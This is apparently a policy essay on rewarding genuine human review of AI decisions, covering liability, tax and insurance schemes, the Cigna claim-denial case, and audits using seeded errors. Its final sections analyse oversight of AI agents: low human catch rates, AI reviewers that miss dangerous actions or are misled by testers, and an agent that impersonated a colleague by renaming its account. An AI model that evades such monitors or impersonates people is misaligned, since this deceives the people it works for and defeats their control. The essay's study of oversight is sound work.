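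Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves, which means paying claims from their own funds. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has a policy covering the AI, so that the system is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. But an insurance policy cannot by itself determine which legal standards apply. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Self-insurance protects patients less, since a young company may have little money left when a claim arrives.

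The agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision. The state could cancel it at any time for any reason. In the newer pilots, reports of a severe patient injury or a critical system failure must reach regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. This safeguard is better than a fixed end date alone because it brings back human review when the evidence for doing without it weakens.

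Prescription renewals are an easy place to start. The drugs are familiar, another clinician has already chosen them, and a second doctor can quickly judge whether a renewal was reasonable. The hip patient's insurer would find it harder to show that its refusals were right, because nobody sees how refused patients would have done if they had received the care. A performance standard for insurers would therefore need the independent panels described earlier.

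### Paying patients without asking who was at fault

Under both supervision and performance standards, some patients who suffer a loss have nobody to recover it from. No-fault compensation, the third option in Haykel's comparison of responses to AI harm, pays these patients from a fund whether or not anyone was careless.

The United States has done this for vaccines since the 1980s. A person who claims a vaccine injury must go through a federal programme before suing the manufacturer. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that occurs within a set time after vaccination. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the compensation. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion. It limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, a figure that Congress set in 1986 and has never raised. New Zealand goes much further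 and compensates most injuries from accidents and medical treatment, but people give up the right to sue for ordinary damages in exchange.

Sweden's system for medical injuries may suit AI decisions better. Patients qualify for compensation if an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury, and they don't have to show that their own doctor was negligent. The hip patient would have to show only that a careful specialist with her whole file would have approved the three weeks. She would not need to find out whether the developer's software, the insurer's quota or the doctor's 50-second review caused the refusal. The doctor would also have less to fear from admitting that the notes went unread.

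The drawback of a fund that compensated everyone is its cost. In the earlier example, the hypothetical insurer's AI and nominal reviewers together leave $18 million of harm on 100,000 claims. Under ordinary liability, the insurer pays $900,000 of that, or $9 a claim, because few patients sue. The fund would need $180 a claim, plus the cost of running it. Some of that would reach policyholders as higher premiums, though the harm already exists and patients currently bear it.

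If all insurers pay the same levy into the fund, none gains by reviewing more carefully. But if each insurer's levy depends on its own errors, careful review would cut the hypothetical insurer's levy from $180 to $80 a claim, for only $5.50 more in reviewer costs. The insurer would then have a reason to hire reviewers even without immunity. If the AI later became so accurate that careful review prevented less harm than it cost, the insurer could stop reviewing without asking a legislature to change a safe harbour's conditions.

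The fund would still need to find mistaken refusals. If it waited for patients to apply, it would miss those who never learned that a refusal was wrong, and an insurer could lower its levy by making refusals harder to question. If it instead audited a random sample of refusals, it could set the levy from the results and write to the patients whose refusals were mistaken.

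## Tax credits, insurance and contract terms as rewards

A levy based on errors gives an insurer a financial reason to review carefully. A tax credit, a cheaper liability policy or a contract that makes a supplier pay for failures could do the same. The hip patient could still sue under any of these arrangements.

### Does the tax system favour machines?

The usual argument for a credit is that taxes already push companies towards automation. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that the US tax code burdens companies much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to do their work. They propose making the marginal tax on hiring and training people equal to the tax on buying equipment and software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo earlier estimated the effective tax rate at about 25% for labour and 5% for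 equipment and software.

Suppose the hip patient's insurer can pay a reviewer $100,000 a year or buy software that does the same job for $105,000. The employer's payroll tax of 7.65% raises the reviewer's cost to $107,650, so the insurer buys the software. Without the tax, it would have kept the reviewer.

*The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes this account. Michel attributes much of the 5% estimate to a mistake about the timing of deductions. Companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, and since 2025 they can do the same with equipment and research. Like most economists, he also assumes that payroll tax mainly lowers wages. If the tax lowers the reviewer's wage to about $92,900, the total cost is $100,000 and the insurer has no reason to switch. Once investors' own taxes are included, the top federal rate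 is about 40% on both wages and corporate profits.

The two sides partly disagree about which taxes to count. An immediate deduction treats software and wages alike in the company's accounts. But it removes most of the company's tax on an investment that only just pays for itself, while a worker whose job only just pays for itself still owes income and payroll tax. Michel thinks this difference is right, because taxing the ordinary return to savings taxes the same wages twice. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy finds that experts across the political spectrum want a neutral tax code, though they would change it in different directions to get one.

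Even if Acemoglu and his colleagues are right, equal taxes would be a poorly targeted reward for supervision, because the insurer would pay less tax on its sales staff and its 50-second doctors as well as its careful doctors. Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) includes a narrower version, tax credits for AI that complements people, in a summary of Acemoglu's programme. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* concedes that work on such AI is hard to target in the abstract. In one of its examples, an AI tool from Schneider Electric suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct, which reportedly halves the time they spend on a report. A company could use the tool to do twice as much work or to employ half as many engineers, and a tax authority couldn't tell which from the purchase.

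A more practical suggestion from the same authors is for the government to use its buying power. Public insurance programmes paid 43% of American health spending in 2023. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. The hip patient is 78, so Medicare, the federal programme for older people, probably pays her insurer. Medicare could pay more to insurers whose refusals are upheld when independent doctors review them.

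### Paying part of a reviewer's wages

The government could also give a credit directly to the reviewers' employer. For example, it could refund 10% of what the hypothetical insurer spends on reviewers. That insurer has 100,000 claims a year, and its patients recover 5% of their losses in court.

| | No review | Nominal review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewers | $0 | $50,000 | $600,000 |
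| Credit | $0 | −$5,000 | −$60,000 |
| Damages paid to patients | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $400,000 |
| **Insurer's total cost** | $1,000,000 | $945,000 | $940,000 |

The credit makes careful review the cheapest option by $5,000, whereas nominal review was the cheapest by $50,000 without it. Taxpayers spend $60,000 to prevent $10 million of harm, and the patients whose cases still go wrong keep the $400,000 that immunity would have taken from them. If patients recovered only 3% of their losses, the insurer would have too little liability for immunity to justify the cost of careful review, but a credit of about 46% would still make careful review worthwhile.

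These results assume that the insurer is honest about what its reviewers do. Suppose it schedules ten minutes for each claim but has its doctors approve the claim in 50 seconds and do other useful work for the rest of the time. The review really costs $50,000, but the insurer claims the credit on $600,000. Its total cost falls to $890,000, less than honest, careful review would cost. A wage credit is therefore about as easy to abuse as immunity, and someone has to verify the review in either case. Abusing the credit does less damage, though, because it costs taxpayers $60,000, whereas an insurer that wrongly obtained immunity would cost its patients the $900,000 they could have recovered.

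An honest employer can also collect a credit for something it was going to do anyway. Suppose an insurer has ten reviewers and plans to keep eight. The government offers a $10,000 credit for each reviewer the insurer keeps, and the insurer decides to keep nine. It receives $90,000, although the credit saved only one job. The government could pay only for reviewers above the number the insurer had planned to keep, but it doesn't know that number, and the insurer has an incentive to claim it planned to dismiss all ten.

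At least one large developer supports proposals of this kind. CFO Dive reports that OpenAI's 2026 policy paper calls for wage-linked incentives to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", modelled on credits for research. The problem of paying for jobs that were safe anyway would apply most to the incentives for retaining workers.

### What the bills in Congress would pay for

Recent bills mostly subsidise training. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in February, would refund 30% of what an employer spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The employer could count course fees, wages during the course and the cost of in-house training. Senator Mark Warner's *Investing in American Workers Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would refund 20% of what a company spends on training above its average for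 the previous three years. The training must lead to a recognised qualification, and Warner's office gives the pay limit for employees as $96,000, which would exclude most doctors.

Suppose a company already spends $1 million a year on training that would qualify under either bill, or $2,000 for each of 500 employees. Under the Gottheimer bill, it receives $300,000 without spending any more. If the credit persuades it to spend another $100,000, it receives $330,000, so the government pays $3.30 for each extra dollar of training. Under the Warner bill, it receives $20,000 for the same increase, because the first million earns no credit.

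Warner's approach is much better targeted, but the three-year average weakens the incentive. Spending an extra $100,000 this year earns a $20,000 credit now but raises the average for the next three years, which can reduce later credits by almost as much. The original American research credit of 1981 had the same flaw, and Congress changed its formula in 1989.

The bill also contains a loophole. If a company spent nothing on training in any one of the previous three years, it receives a credit of 10% of its whole training spending instead. A company that spends $1 million every year earns no credit, but it would earn $400,000 over four years if it trained nobody in one of them and spent the same $4 million over the other three. Measuring the increase from a fixed past period would remove both problems until that period became too old to be a useful baseline.

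Neither bill requires the employee to supervise anything. A doctor's course in prompt engineering would qualify for the Gottheimer credit even if the doctor never checked an AI's output afterward. The trial of 44 trained physicians also showed that training doesn't fully protect reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions.

### A tax on automation

A government could tax companies that do without human reviewers, instead of subsidising the reviewers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue for such a tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, competing companies automate so much that their own owners lose money, so the argument for the tax doesn't rely on sympathy for workers.

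This is because workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages. The worker then has less to spend, but the company's competitors bear most of the lost sales.

If the wage for a task is $100, then under the paper's illustrative values AI does the task for $30 and the company saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so is $70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The industry has seven companies, so the one that automated the task loses only $5 of those sales.

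Tasks also get harder to automate as a company automates more of them. Suppose the cost of fitting the AI into the business rises evenly from almost nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Before this cost, each company gains $65 from automating a task, so it automates 65% of its tasks. The seven companies together gain only $35 from each automated task before the same cost, so they would all do better to stop at 35%. Automation raises each company's profit by about $1.60 for every task it started with if they all go to 65%, and by about $6.10 if they all stop at 35%. But no company will stop alone, because it would give up its own savings and still lose sales when its competitors lay off workers.

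The best tax charges each company for the sales that its competitors lose:

*tax per automated task* = *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*), where *ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

Here *w* is the wage, *η* the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, *λ* the share of income they spend on the industry's products, and *N* the number of companies. In the example, *ℓ* is $35 and the tax is $30. The tax reduces the company's gain from $65 to $35, so the company stops at 35%. A tax on profits wouldn't do this, because it takes the same percentage whatever the company decides, so the most profitable choice stays the same. If displaced workers recovered all their income, the best tax would be zero, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, it would become a subsidy for automation.

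A government could estimate these quantities for a whole industry, but the tax is sensitive to them. Reviewers laid off by health insurers probably don't spend half their income on health insurance. If they spend 5%, the tax falls from $30 to $3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that layoffs also reduce spending in other industries, which would justify a higher rate, but their formula doesn't show how much higher. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

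To collect the tax, the tax authority must know how many tasks each company has automated, so industry averages are not enough. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest compulsory reporting, payroll records and audits of what companies buy. A July 2026 bill described by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) would help a little by making employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

The model also has no reviewers, since either a person or an AI does each task. Legislators writing a real tax would have to decide whether the insurer's refusal in the hip patient's case counts as automated if a doctor approved it in 50 seconds. If the doctor's approval exempts the refusal, the insurer can avoid a $30 tax with a review that costs $0.50, and the tax rewards nominal review. Otherwise, the law has to define meaningful review, which legislators have found hard to do.

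Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would tax the companies that sell AI, which mostly avoids the need to measure automation. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, they would pay on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small units of text that developers already use to measure usage. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar explains that taxing the higher figure stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The rate would start low and rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and elder care. A company that runs a freely available model itself would pay the tax only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so in those cases the tax authority would have to judge what the AI was for.

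Sales of AI are easier to observe than automation, but they measure it poorly. A scoring system that replaces a doctor's judgement may use no tokens, while a doctor who spends ten minutes questioning a chatbot about a patient's file may use thousands. The tax could therefore make careful supervision more expensive. Michel adds that a tax on AI that businesses use as an input builds up through each stage of production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect taxation to shift away from labour, but they too would distinguish between AI services that consumers buy and AI that businesses use as an input.

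### Cheaper liability insurance

Insurance is a more accurate reward than immunity but often a weaker one. Careful review would save the hypothetical health insurer $500,000 a year in damages compared with nominal review, and a liability insurer that could tell the two apart would cut the premium by up to that amount. The extra reviewers cost $550,000, so the health insurer would still choose nominal review. A fair premium only passes on the incentive that liability already provides, and liability here covers 5% of the harm. A flat premium would be worse, because the health insurer could stop reviewing altogether without paying more.

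Some insurers have begun to avoid the risk of generative AI instead of pricing it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and another applies to policies for products and completed work. The exclusions depend on whether generative AI was involved, so a company gains nothing under them by having a person check the output.

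Exclusions for generative AI have limited reach. Each insurer decides whether to use them, a system that only predicts a discharge date may not count as generative, and general liability policies often exclude professional services anyway. A large company that loses its cover has more reason to be careful because it now pays for its own mistakes, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave the injured person with little compensation.

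Insurers that still offer professional liability cover increasingly ask applicants where they use AI and whether a person checks the output. The hip patient's insurer, if it applied for such cover, could truthfully answer yes to both. A false answer is riskier because the liability insurer may later refuse to pay a claim, but that refusal can also leave the injured person without compensation.

No insurer appears to have published a premium that falls when a person reviews the AI's output. Insurers usually base discounts on past claims, and they have few such records for supervised AI. Some specialist policies, such as those from Munich Re and Armilla, instead rely on testing the AI system and pay out if it later performs worse than expected. In this small market, at least, insurers have found measured results easier to price than human review.

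### A supplier that promises to pay

Contracts can also reward real supervision. Suppose a company buys AI-written engineering reports from a supplier that says its engineers can take over when the AI fails. The buyer can't see whether those engineers exist or still have the necessary skill. In Andreas Bauer's model in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the supplier proves its claim by promising to pay if a report fails. Capable engineers fix more of the AI's failures, so a supplier that has them pays out less often, and the promise costs it less than it would cost a supplier that is bluffing.

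Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject, which the paper discloses. He founded and runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a book for practitioners that draws on this research.

The promised payment must be large enough to compensate the buyer, but small enough for the supplier to afford and for a court to enforce. If a failed report costs the buyer $100,000 and the buyer can prove 80% of failures, the supplier must promise $125,000 for each proven failure to make up for the unproven ones. If the buyer checks reports with an AI built on the same model as the supplier's, the two AIs will miss some of the same errors. If that hides a quarter of the failures the buyer could otherwise have proved, the buyer can prove only 60%, and the payment must rise to about $167,000.

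A court may refuse to enforce this promise because it exceeds the actual loss. Many legal systems limit penalties in contracts so that nobody has to pay a ruinous sum for a small breach. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost almost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time. Bauer asks what would happen if courts treated maintaining human backup as a legitimate interest too.

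| Law | Treatment of a promise above the actual loss | Result in Bauer's model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gives no weight to interests beyond compensation | Courts keep to compensation |
| Austria | Lets judges reduce it | Courts keep to compensation |
| England, and India since December 2025 | Allows it if it is in proportion to a legitimate interest | Courts could settle on compensation or on larger sums |
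| Germany, between merchants | Doesn't let judges reduce it | Courts probably settle on larger sums |

The result under English law is uncertain because the reasoning is circular. Courts will protect backup as an interest only if buyers are paying for it. Buyers will pay for it only if they can tell from suppliers' promises which ones have it, which requires courts to enforce promises of large payments. In Bauer's calibration, the practice sustains itself if people expect courts to enforce payments above 1.77 times the actual loss, and collapses if they expect less.

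The insurance exclusions could do lasting damage here. A supplier without insurance can promise only what it could pay from its own funds. A short interruption in insurance has no lasting effect, but if the amount a supplier can promise stays below the dividing line for long enough, courts stop seeing an interest to protect and don't change their minds when insurance returns.

Bauer had the core logic checked by computer, so the doubts are about the assumptions. He chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised backup as a legitimate interest. Companies can also avoid much of the problem by drafting the contract differently. Penalty rules apply to payments for breaking a contract, so a buyer could instead offer a low basic fee and a large bonus for each report that doesn't fail.

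The promise also rewards results more than human supervision. A supplier with no engineers and a nearly perfect AI could afford to make the same promise. Most buyers won't mind, but those who want human backup for a rare disaster would learn little about it from a promise the supplier almost never has to keep.

Compared with immunity, this reward costs outsiders nothing and is hard to abuse, because the supplier risks its own money. But it protects only the buyer. If the hip patient's insurer hires an outside firm to review its refusals, the firm makes its promise to the insurer, not the patient. The insurer saves money when the firm wrongly approves a refusal, so it has little reason to complain.

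A promise from the insurer to its own members would suit her better. Suppose the hypothetical insurer promised $500 for every wrong refusal, on top of any damages, and one in ten of the patients entitled to the money claimed it. The promise would cost $180,000 a year with nominal review and $80,000 with careful review, making careful review the cheaper choice overall. The insurer's total cost would still rise from $950,000 to $1.08 million, so it would make the promise only if doing so brought in at least $130,000 in extra profit from new customers, or if a regulator required it.

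## Checking that supervision is real, including over AI agents

Most of these rewards depend on careful review, so somebody has to check that the review was careful. The company holds most of the evidence and benefits from looking diligent. An auditor therefore needs measures that are hard to fake.

### Three hundred thousand denials in two months

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. The system compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis, and flags the claim if Cigna doesn't cover that procedure for that diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signs the denial. According to internal records, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

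Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software, not AI, that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it runs only after the patient has been treated. It also said that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The members suing Cigna call this step "superficial rubber-stamping".

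The number of cases can be used to check whether review was real without relying on the disputed 1.2 seconds. ProPublica reported that one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Someone who worked eight hours every weekday in those months and did nothing else would have had 328 hours, or just under ten seconds a claim. Even at the hip patient's doctor's pace of 50 seconds a file, that many claims would have taken almost 1,700 hours. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes, which the software had already done, but nobody can read a patient's record in that time.

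Cigna's public reply was mostly about what PxDx covers, which has little bearing on how carefully doctors reviewed the claims. A quick check may be sensible for a cheap test's bill, but the doctor's signature is then poor evidence of medical judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit continue. The members' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

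No court has ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the court's schedule sets the trial for November 2027. If a regulator had required a log of each review as a condition of a reward, it could have had the basic facts within weeks.

### Six measures and their weak points

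| Measure | What it can show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | The reviewer had too little time to read the file | Leave files open while reviewers do other work |
| Caseload | The longest average time each file could have had | List extra doctors who review nothing |
| Override rate | Reviewers sometimes change the output | Set a quota of trivial changes |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Reviewers notice mistakes | Warn the reviewers, or plant obvious mistakes |
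| Independent re-review | The final decisions were right | Pick a friendly panel, or send it only a summary |
| Authority to refuse | Reviewers can act on their doubts | Grant the authority on paper and penalise slow reviewers |

Time spent and caseload can show that a review was nominal, but they can't establish that it was meaningful, since a doctor can have a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A log of which documents the doctor opened is more useful. In the hip patient's case, it would show whether the doctor had opened the physiotherapist's notes.

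A low override rate is informative only if the auditor knows how often the AI errs. If the AI gets 4% of claims wrong and reviewers change 0.1% of its outputs, they are correcting at most one error in 40.

An auditor can test a reviewer's authority by listing the cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the AI and finding out what happened next, such as whether managers reversed the decisions or gave the reviewer less work. The auditor should also ask how the company rates its reviewers. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who receives such a scorecard has a reason not to open a file, though ProPublica did not report that Cigna paid doctors to deny claims.

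Someone outside the company has to re-review its decisions. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured by Cigna, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

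Appeals are a free source of outside review, but a biased one. ProPublica cites a congressional letter about Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, whose members appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and won about 80% of those appeals. For every 100 refusals, that means about 20 were appealed, 16 were reversed and 80 were never re-examined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may have won by sending new information, so the 80% reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals. An auditor would learn even less from appeals about PxDx, because Cigna expected only 5% of those denials to be appealed. Auditors could fill the gap by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

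### How many errors an audit needs

To seed an error, the auditor takes a file on which independent doctors agree, replaces the AI's correct recommendation with a wrong one, and sends it to a reviewer in the usual way. The auditor then intercepts the decision before it can affect a patient. If the reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

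1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 50% and 70%. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 370 seeded errors.

A hundred seeded errors are enough to judge a company but not its individual doctors. If ten doctors receive ten errors each, a doctor who catches six has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

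An insurer that wants to set premiums by catch rate needs hundreds of seeded errors, but an auditor who only wants to detect nominal review needs far fewer. In the earlier insurer example, nominal reviewers caught 10% of errors and careful ones caught 60%. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors and requires reviewers to catch at least seven. If each error is an independent test, fewer than 1 in 100 nominal teams would pass and fewer than 1 in 100 careful teams would fail. A test this small can therefore protect a reward from blatant abuse.

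The alternative is to have independent doctors decide a random sample of files again to look for the AI's natural errors. The work this takes depends on how good the AI is. The table assumes each file takes ten minutes and costs $6, as careful review did in the insurer example.

| AI's error rate | Files needed to find about 100 errors | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 420 | $15,000 |
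| 2% | 5,000 | 830 | $30,000 |
| 0.2% | 50,000 | 8,300 | $300,000 |

That insurer decides 100,000 claims a year. If the AI made errors in 0.2% of them, the auditor would have to redo half the claims, which would cost half as much as carefully reviewing them all. As the AI improves, an audit that relies on its natural errors becomes harder, just when the regulator most needs to know whether the reviewers still help.

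Seeding avoids this problem because the auditor chooses how many errors to plant, but it can change how reviewers behave. If an AI errs in 0.2% of files and the auditor plants 100 more errors in a batch of 2,500, reviewers see a mistake about every 24 files instead of every 500, and will probably pay more attention than usual. Spreading the same 100 errors over the year's 100,000 claims raises the error rate only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but the auditor has to wait a year for the result.

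The seeded errors should also resemble the AI's real ones, so the auditor can reuse mistakes from past files. The auditor should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

### Why approving every step fails with AI agents

These methods suit a system that makes one recommendation per case, but an AI agent takes many actions to finish one task. Suppose the hip patient's insurer switches to an agent that finds her records, requests the physiotherapist's notes, compares them with the coverage policy, writes the refusal and sends it. A doctor who approves each action in turn could still overlook an early mistake. If the agent downloads only the first page of the notes and misses the line about stairs, every later step will look sensible.

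Errors of this kind seem to be common when agents fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run and took another 67% of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

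The study also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An AI annotated the study's 95 runs. All of them were failures, so the study can't show how often agents go wrong.

The other difficulty is the number of requests a person would have to review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted area of the computer and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted a person to ask for permission. A second AI reviewed those 720 and denied seven. If its judgements were right, a human reviewer would have approved about a hundred harmless requests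 for every one worth refusing.

People respond to this by approving nearly everything. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write.

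Most requests are harmless, so the 97% figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

People caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, give or take about 2 percentage points. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked only six that the AI reviewer had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

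Anthropic sells the AI reviewer as part of its product. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, and developers protecting real work might check more carefully. But the catch rate would have to be several times higher before step-by-step approval deserved a reward, and its fall after 50 requests suggests that longer tasks would lower it.

### How people actually check an agent's work

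Developers who use agents every day have mostly stopped trying to follow each step. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers supervised largely in advance, by restricting what the agent could touch and agreeing on a plan with it, and rarely watched it work. This may be partly because they gave it small tasks, so the findings may not apply to agents that run for hours.

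When the developers reviewed the agent's work, they used four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that it all "looked legit". An auditor's log would have recorded a complete review, even though the developer was poorly placed to judge the code.

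Some developers read closely. One approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on. But when an agent fixes one thing it may change others, so a careful reviewer has to reread the whole result after each fix.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants could correct the agent as it worked and check its answers. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, participant and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect a set of recipes, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which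 listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the most errors with a summary built around what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old display. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a reason not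 to accept a reviewer's own assurance as evidence.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also points to a conflict of roles, since the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who wants the task finished. The paper suggests building in pauses at important moments, rotating supervisors, and training them to recognise fatigue. These proposals are sensible, and seeded errors would be a good way to test whether they work.

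### Fewer approvals, samples and AI reviewers

An agent could instead ask for approval only before an action that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce 80 requests, few enough for a person to give each one proper attention. The estimate is rough, because an AI classified the actions and could see only part of each customer's system.

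"Irreversible" is also a risky word to put in a law. The insurer could call its refusal reversible because the patient can appeal, but an appeal won't undo a second fracture. Being able to undo an agent's actions doesn't guarantee a good result either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, and that in the others the agent would often have repeated the same bad plan. A statute would do better to list the actions that need approval, such as refusing care, paying out money, deleting records and sending private data outside the company. The person approving them should see the original documents, because the agent's summary may contain the error.

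Having users approve the plan before the agent starts might also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. They engage more with plans, though many of the plan rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake they caught.

Another option is to have a person watch while the agent runs, which moves the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Experienced Claude Code users seem to do this. They approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions and interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, compared with about 20% and 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this pattern as a sign of active monitoring, which it may be, but interruptions only show what people noticed. Human involvement falls as the work gets harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

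Sampling finished tasks shows how often the whole arrangement fails. The auditor should sample whole tasks rather than single actions, because small error rates add up over a task. If an agent gets 99.9% of its actions right and its errors are independent, 18% of its 200-action tasks will contain at least one error. Sampling finds harm only after it has happened, so it suits frequent decisions with limited harm better than rare disasters.

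AI reviewers can examine every action before it happens without getting tired. OpenAI's reviewer denied the action in 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but real cases may be harder. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of its AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

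OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying too much on these systems. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Each company also checks its agents with its own models, so an agent and the model checking it may make the same mistakes.

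Making a person answerable for the AI reviewer covers some of these gaps, but only if that person sees more than the cases it escalates. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the 720 requests reached a human. The AI reviewer had already classed those three as dangerous, so checking them could not show what it had wrongly approved. The responsible person would also need to check a random sample of the 713 approvals and have the authority to tighten the rules or stop the agent.

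### What a legal reward could recognise

A reward scheme should give no credit for approving an agent's every step. If it did, the record would show thousands of human decisions, and a company would be rewarded most for the agents that interrupted people most often.

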